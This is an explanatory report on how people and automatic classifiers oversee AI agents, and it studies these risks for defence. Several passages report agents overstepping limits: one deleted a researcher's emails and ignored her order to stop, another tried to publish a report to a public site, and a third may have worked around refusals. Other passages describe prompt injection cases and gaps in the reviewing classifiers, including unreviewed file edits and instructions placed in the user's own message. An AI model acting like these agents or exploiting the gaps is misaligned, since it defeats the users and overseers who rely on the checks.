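Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. And 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The 97% leaves out many decisions because these users had stopped seeing some of the prompts.

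### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Researchers can count the dangerous commands people miss only if they know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

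Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, and the check blocked 937 (89%). The company reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other two numbers in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
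|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If people had reviewed only the 116 commands that the check let through, they would have stopped about 5% of them. They might do better in practice, since they would see far fewer prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

The 89% is hard to judge without a false alarm rate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of its employees' ordinary actions, so it wasn't simply refusing most requests. Anthropic has since changed the check.

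The testers did worse as sessions went on, approving about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as the number grows, may explain some or all of this 12-point increase. It can't explain the high approval rate early in the session, before many prompts had built up.

Even that may be too much, because Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned testers to longer or shorter sessions at random. A tester who reads every prompt gets through fewer of them, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Placing the dangerous command at a random point for each tester, and counting those who never reached it, would help separate fatigue from differences between testers.

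The high failure rate at the start needs another explanation. Some testers may have been used to approving prompts at work, and others may not have understood the command. They also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Under the rule for when a check is worth making, someone who believes that nothing in the test environment matters has no reason to spend even a few seconds on a prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

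Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default for many customers. It had earlier written that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The new results suggest that such people are rare, at least among paid testers. Developers protecting their own work may be more careful, but to match the check they would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

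### When the prompt explains more

People check agents' actions better when they have more information and more reason to refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into its report. This kind of attack, in which an attacker controls an agent through text it reads, is called prompt injection. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

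Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column is calculated from the pooled results.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
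| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

With more information, people became more cautious and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues point out that the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and few developers would spend that long every day on requests that are nearly always harmless.

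In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who judged every action separately blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones.

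Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people in this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who judged every one, but they did not feel noticeably less in control.

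### Do reviewers relax as they gain experience?

Anthropic's experiment covered single sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes over months in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back.

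| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments fell by 22%. A simpler comparison, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

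In January 2025, reviewers approved code from agents less often than code from people working on the same projects. By June, they approved agents' code about ten percentage points more often than people's, partly because the approval rate for people's code had fallen.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before, and so would not have commented less. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to question, so if the agents improved during 2025, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as attentive.

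The other evidence doesn't settle this either. Pull requests did not get smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but the two are hard to separate because experience grows over time. The median time between an agent submitting code and a review arriving also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, although the code may have spent much of that time waiting in a queue. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that higher approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

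### Hidden defects after a visible failure

Planting known defects avoids this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

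Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they usually didn't suspect they had. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the misses that had a rating.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code for calculating a member's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30.

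A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax.

The second figure is suspiciously low, however, and comes from only six people. If their extra alertness had merely worn off, their success rate should have returned to about the 39% average, not fallen to 9%. The six may have been weaker programmers or had harder tasks. The gap remained when Dissanayake and colleagues tried to adjust for task differences, but they too treat the result as only suggestive. Overall, participants fixed roughly 40% of hidden defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure.

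Participants improved more clearly between the two halves of the study. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after learning how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may explain part of this, but participants had also received the kind of feedback that people who miss an attack seldom get. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent.

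### Attacks and ordinary errors

These studies measure people's responses to different dangers. Yu and colleagues counted approvals of ordinary code and did not measure misses. The other studies measured misses, and the table compares them.

| Study | What went wrong | How common it was | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command, whatever its cause | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
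| Hossain and colleagues | An attack on the agent | Half of the requests | 45% with a short description, 76% with the best prompt |
| Yan | The agent did more than the user asked | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% when people judged every action |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | An ordinary coding error | 2 of 6 tasks, plus two with visible errors | 39% |

People did worst where harmful cases were rarest, which fits the prevalence effect. But the studies also differed in who took part, what they had at stake and how hard the problem was to see. None of them varied how common harmful cases were, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

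An attack can be harder to notice than an error, because the attacker can design it to look like part of the job. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. So people probably notice attacks less often than the results for ordinary errors suggest.

Anthropic's result applies to some extent to both agents' mistakes and attacks, because a command that deletes a database is just as destructive whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or followed an attacker's. But the command the testers saw was plainly dangerous, and an attacker would try to find one whose danger was harder to notice.

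### How developers decide when to look closely

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

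Few respondents treated every request alike. More than three quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to change or delete something or to gain extra powers over the computer, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. In deciding how closely to supervise the agent's work overall, 70% considered how important or risky the task was, and 32% supervised it less closely once it had proved reliable. Deadlines also mattered, and one interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code.

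These habits are self-reported, and people may be less careful than they say. Still, looking harder when more is at stake roughly follows the rule for worthwhile checks, though it works less well when the danger isn't visible. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to approve read-only requests, but a file or web page can contain an attacker's instructions, so reading it may be the first step of an attack.

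People also supervise agents without approving each action. In the survey, 69% said they stepped in while the agent was working, 52% checked the result afterwards and 51% set limits in advance. Claude Code users seem to move in this direction as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic figures showing that users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they are new, and in over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. People who approve fewer actions one by one may therefore have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

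Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time and the agent obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Even after refusing an agent's requests, a person may not know whether the refusals worked. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had turned down several of an agent's requests while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

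## How can AI systems be designed so that safety does not depend on a person noticing?

Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even when they saw the most informative prompt. Designers can instead take the decision away from the person, so that an attack fails whether or not anyone recognises it. Some login systems already work this way.

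### Logins that can't be phished

A password works for anyone who knows it, so a fake login page only has to persuade someone to type it. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that the user never sees and so can't give away. It works like this:

1. When someone sets up a passkey, their phone or computer creates two linked keys for that website. The website gets the public key. The device keeps the private key, along with a record of the website's address.
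2. At each login, the website sends a new random number.
3. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address of the page that is actually open.
4. If there is one, the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the random number and the address.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose a worker follows a link in a phishing email to a perfect copy of their bank's login page. The copy has a different address, so the browser finds no passkey for it and the login fails. Even if the worker is fooled, they have no password to type. The bank would reject even a signature made for the fake page, because the signature would contain the wrong address.

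Security advice asks people to compare addresses themselves, which Herley calculated would take far more time than it saves. With a passkey, the browser makes the comparison at every login. The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, define phishing resistance as protection that doesn't rely on the user's vigilance. *Secure by Design*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published in 2023, applies the same principle to software in general and asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security.

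Passkeys protect only the login, so a worker who uses one can still pay a fake invoice. If the website also accepts a password, an attacker can try to steal the password instead. Websites also need a way to let in people who have lost their devices, and if a helpdesk employee decides whether a caller is genuine, safety again depends on a person noticing.

### Limiting what an agent can do

No single comparison can protect an AI agent in this way, because agents have to read untrusted material and do many different tasks. But designers can make some harmful actions impossible and others easy to undo.

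| Safeguard | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from sensitive systems | A coding agent works in a sealed-off area without access to the internet or to files outside the project | Damage inside that area |
| Narrow permissions | An agent that summarises invoices can read them but can't pay them | Misuse of the access it does have |
| Reversible actions | The software keeps earlier versions of every file, or holds each email for ten minutes before sending it | Harm that nobody discovers in time |
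| Actions never allowed automatically | The agent can't send passwords outside the company, and a person who wants to do so has to do it themselves | Harmful actions that the rule doesn't cover or the software doesn't recognise |

OpenAI uses the first safeguard in its coding agent, Codex. By default the agent has no network access and can usually change files only in the current project. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker has misled the agent. A separate policy determines when the agent must ask before going beyond them.

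Isolation takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that a task requiring the internet breaks the isolation. People may also remove limits that get in their way. OpenAI warns that frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions or write rules that allow too much. In its internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

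Software can prevent some of this. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, ignores such broad rules while it is on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings also can't turn on auto mode. Someone who downloads a stranger's project therefore doesn't adopt the stranger's choice of safeguards.

Reversible actions need less protection in advance, because people can correct mistakes afterwards. Instead of asking users to approve such an action, Yan suggests showing a short countdown and going ahead unless they cancel. This suits an agent that moves files between folders, but not one that sends money abroad.

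### How an automatic reviewer works

Many useful actions are too risky to allow unconditionally but too common to ban, so several companies now have a second AI model review the agent's proposed actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that since version 2.1.283, new interactive sessions on every plan start by default in auto mode, which includes this kind of review.

Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three groups. The agent can read and search files without review, because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. The reviewing model, or classifier, checks almost everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

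The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the verdict. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker's instructions would be there. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

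Without it, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some more context, such as whether the destination for code is public or private.

The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding. This saves time because the large majority of actions pass the first stage and skip the second.

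The classifier has more than twenty standard rules for what to block, covering actions that destroy data, leak it, weaken security or affect other people's work. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) doesn't authorise an agent to delete branches that colleagues share. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

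When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

A separate scan checks whatever the agent reads for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any. To succeed, an attack therefore has to get past the scan, mislead the agent and produce an action that the classifier accepts.

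OpenAI offers a similar arrangement in Codex, called auto-review. The agent works in an isolated area and must request permission to act outside it. A separate reviewing agent approves or denies each request and gives a reason. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Isolation is the first safeguard, so the reviewer only has to judge actions that would cross the boundary.

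### How often the reviewer is wrong

The results depend heavily on the test. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested it on instructions that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go.

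| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary actions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real actions that went too far | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, the 160 actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not given |

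The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the classifier to detect too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Vague instructions make this problem worse, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Ji and colleagues describe their study as a stress test and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures.

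They also found that the classifier doesn't cover edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. These edits made up about 37% of the actions in their test. Agents often made them when the usual command wasn't available, and an edit could have the same effect as running the command. Keeping earlier versions of a file doesn't help if the edit has consequences outside the project before anyone reads it. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

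One of those changes followed a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

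The unseen attacks are the better test because a company can tune its software to catch examples it knows about. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 120 in 1,000, it would now miss about 60 of those plus 18 it used to catch, or roughly 8% in total. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

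Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

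This comparison is weaker than it looks. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have chosen manual approval more often. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report for either mode. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both. A model also assigned the grades, and it may have misjudged what some users wanted.

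In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, trying 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

Auto mode explains little of Claude's result, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the Claude models on average without it or any other added safeguard. By the rule of three, 720 failed attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But if the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, the attempts count as only 72 independent ones, and the limit is closer to 4%. The testers had originally designed the attacks to work against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had updated auto-review by the time the results came out. The developer Willison (2026)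 wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

An attacker could also try to fool the user instead of the agent. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, placed instructions to take particular actions in the agent's background instructions and recorded which actions auto mode allowed. When the same instructions were in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action, because its classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised. Someone who believes a phishing email and tells an agent to follow its instructions may therefore get little protection, unless the software never allows that action automatically.

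### Approving plans and consequences

Automatic review leaves fewer decisions for people, so designers can choose the ones where human attention is most useful. Reviewing the agent's plan is a natural place to start, because the plan shows what the agent intends to do before it acts, and the user can judge well whether that is what they wanted. Claude Code users reject a high share of plans, which suggests that many users read them.

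A user who approves an agent's plan can't foresee an attack that the agent encounters later in a file or web page. The approval helps against such an attack only if the software prevents the agent from departing from the plan. For example, if a user approves a plan to read ten invoices and write a summary, the software could block any attempt to send email, because the plan didn't include it.

Hossain and colleagues designed their prompt to address a different weakness. An action can look harmless until someone connects it with earlier steps. The prompt shows the user's original instructions word for word, the exact action, and a sentence about what the action would lead to. In the earlier invoice example, the user reads that the agent built the attachment from the full invoice details, and can then open the records behind that statement.

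This prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, compared with a chronological log of the same facts, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. A summary should be most useful in these cases, although 30 requests is a small sample.

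Hossain and colleagues had more success with a defense that didn't rely on people. Software recorded where the contents of each file came from, compared every proposed action with the user's instructions, and automatically blocked violations and unclear cases. They tested this with two small AI models, each in 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

| | Attacks that did harm, without blocking | Attacks that did harm, with blocking | Harmless tasks finished, without blocking | Harmless tasks finished, with blocking |
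|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
| Second model | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

Blocking prevented nearly nine in ten of the harmful outcomes, but each model finished four fewer tasks. In a separate test of its judgement, the software detected 89% of violations. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instructions, it detected only 37.5% of violations that built up over several steps. The software had complete and trustworthy records of what the agent did, which real products may lack. With partial records, it caught fewer violations, and the agent finished only 77% of harmless tasks.

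### Asking at calculated intervals

A long task needs checks along the way, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model for timing these checks to minimise the total time it takes to finish a task correctly.

A check takes time even if everything is fine. If it reveals a mistake, the user also has to find the first wrong step and correct it, and the agent has to redo the work from there. The model calculates the expected recovery time by multiplying the chance that the first mistake happened at each step by the time needed to recover from it, then adding up the results. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for the next check after each step.

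A simplified version shows what matters. Suppose checking takes c seconds, each step has a small chance e of being wrong, and it takes r seconds in total to inspect one step and redo one. The best number of steps between checks is then roughly

k = √[2c ÷ (e × r)]

If c is 10 seconds and r is 20 seconds, an agent that gets one step in ten wrong should stop about every three steps, and an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong should stop about every 32. The second agent's mistakes are a hundred times rarer, but its interval is only ten times as long because a mistake discovered later wastes more work.

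Zhou and colleagues tested their full model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People took an average of 229 seconds to finish tasks with the calculated checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The checkpoints reduced completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

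The simulated agents made mistakes in 7% to 12.5% of steps, and every mistake could be fixed by redoing the work. An attack that leaks a document is much rarer, and redoing the task correctly would still leave the document in the attacker's hands. Because the formula counts the leak as only a few lost minutes, an agent following it would ask far too seldom. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit, and suggest extending the model to losses other than time and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

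### Rules that users write themselves

People could also make decisions in advance, when no task is waiting and no attacker is involved. Yan tested this by letting people set their own rules for four kinds of action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than people who judged each action separately. Most of their rules were set to "ask", and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. The experiment doesn't show why they said yes more often than people who had set no rules.

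The rules that did settle a question worked as intended. "Never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without further attention from the user, although they also stopped 11 that the task required. The assistant never needed to read private information in the simulated day, so a "never" rule for this would have prevented every such intrusion without blocking anything the task required. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know what the assistant would need later, so keeping the choice open was understandable. The rules also reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan included the time spent writing them, they did not reliably save time.

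Another group in the experiment had an AI model screen the actions first. It allowed 8 of the 18 automatically and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 unrequested ones. This raised the share of prompts that were for unrequested actions to 70%, from 39% when people saw everything. People still blocked only 54% of the unrequested actions after screening, compared with 60% without it, which suggests that rarity was not the main reason people approved them.

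The groups were small, and unrequested actions were common in both. Still, the result suggests that a better selection of prompts doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A company that wants firm limits should probably set some of them itself and let users ask for exceptions.

### False alarms and misplaced trust

Automatic reviewers also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, only about one in six of its blocks stops a dangerous action. False alarms do less damage here than with human reviewers, because the agent usually responds by trying another approach. The user doesn't have to investigate, so they have no reason to start ignoring alarms. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the classifier blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early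 on.

False alarms make a check that blocks often look more useful than it is. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

Users may also pay less attention once they know that software is checking. Whether this leaves them less safe depends on how careful they were before. A developer who caught 90% of dangerous commands and then left everything to a classifier that catches 83% would miss 17% instead of 10%. A developer who missed 86%, like the average tester, would miss only 17% after doing the same.

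AI reviewers can make a mistake similar to the one people make. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review short financial briefs drafted by another AI model. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the correct ones. Its instructions stated that a lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. Given those times, checking all nine figures saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

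When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at an error rate between 2% and 5%. He then gave it 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error.

| What the reviewer was told about the error rate | Reviews without a single lookup | Briefs that still contained an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the truth) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
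| 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat this figure as unverified | 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

The reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error, so all the errors that got through were ones it hadn't looked for. The warning made little difference. The reviewer noted in 26 reviews that the 3% was unverified, then checked nothing.

The reviewer was a single model whose instructions stated the costs, and it was looking for wrong figures, not attacks. But it decided which checks were worthwhile much as a sensible person would, and it failed because its information was wrong. A designer can avoid this by setting in advance how much checking to do on actions that could cause serious harm, and by not telling the reviewer how reliable the agent has been.

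### Keeping people responsible

Human approval is most worthwhile when the possible loss is large. Suppose one change in 1,000 to a live database would do $500,000 of damage, and a classifier misses 17% of these harmful changes. The expected loss is then $85 per change. If a careful reviewer would catch half of what the classifier misses, a review is worth $42.50, or 85 minutes of the reviewer's time at $30 an hour. If the damage were only $50, a review would be worth about half a second of that time.

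People may also have knowledge that isn't available to the software, such as whether a supplier has changed banks or whether a colleague still needs a file. To use it, they need time, relevant information and the authority to refuse. Someone who gets a hundred prompts a day has little chance to do so, and shouldn't take all the blame when one goes wrong. Much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided what the agent could access and which actions it could take without approval.

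Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several organisations work together. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation controls. They also warn that the amount to oversee can outgrow people's capacity to intervene.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable those people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. With some exceptions,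 two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

This duty doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the first group. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to make sure that the people overseeing them are competent.

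Most email and coding agents probably won't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, although an agent that ranks job applicants could. Article 14 of the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. The studies of permission prompts suggest that adding a prompt and a training slide about automation bias would not give a company effective oversight. Having people make fewer decisions, with enough time and information for each, would be closer to what the article requires.

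### An email agent with and without layers

Suppose a company's employees ask an email agent 100,000 times a year to forward a document. In 100 of these cases, an email that the agent reads contains hidden instructions to send a confidential document to a criminal. The agent follows the hidden instructions 20% of the time. These numbers are invented.

In the prompt-only design, the agent can open any document in the employee's account, and the employee must approve every email before the agent sends it. Employees approve 80% of the harmful emails, slightly below the rate at which the testers approved dangerous commands.

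The layered design has four safeguards. The agent can open only the document the employee has selected. It can send documents only to addresses on a list the company maintains, which stops 80% of the harmful emails. A separate AI model compares each email with the employee's request and stops 80% of the harmful ones that remain. Finally, the employee has to approve any email with a confidential document, using a prompt that shows the real recipient and file. Employees review 5,000 emails a year this way and stop half of the harmful ones.

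| | Prompt-only design | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a year | 100 | 100 |
| The agent follows the instructions | 20 | 20 |
| The recipient is on the approved list | No list | 4 |
| The automatic reviewer misses the attack | No reviewer | 0.8 |
| The employee approves the email | 16 | 0.4 |
| Prompts that employees see in a year | 100,000 | 5,000 |

The company would lose 16 documents a year with the first design and about 0.4 with the second, layered design. At ten seconds per prompt, employees would spend 278 hours a year on approvals with the first and 14 with the second. Even if employees stopped paying attention and approved everything, the company would lose 0.8 documents a year with the layered design, compared with 20 with the first.

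The selection rule also limits the damage, because an agent that can open only one document in an account cannot leak the others.

The figure of 0.4 optimistically assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A criminal who controls a real supplier's email account could defeat all three with one deception. The address may be on the approved list, the automatic reviewer may find that the email fits the employee's request, and the employee will recognise the supplier's name.

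Suppose this happens with 10% of the harmful emails, while each safeguard still misses the same share overall (20%, 20% and 50%). Among the other 90%, the safeguards must then miss 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The chance that a harmful email gets through is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9) × (1/9) × (4/9) ≈ 0.105

which is about five times the 0.02 in the table. The company would lose about two documents a year instead of 0.4, although every safeguard would look just as good as before when tested separately. To find out how safe the design really is, the company would have to test all the layers together against the same attacks. Adding another layer that trusts the supplier's address would hardly help. A phone call to the supplier, on a number from the company's own records, relies on information that the criminal doesn't control.
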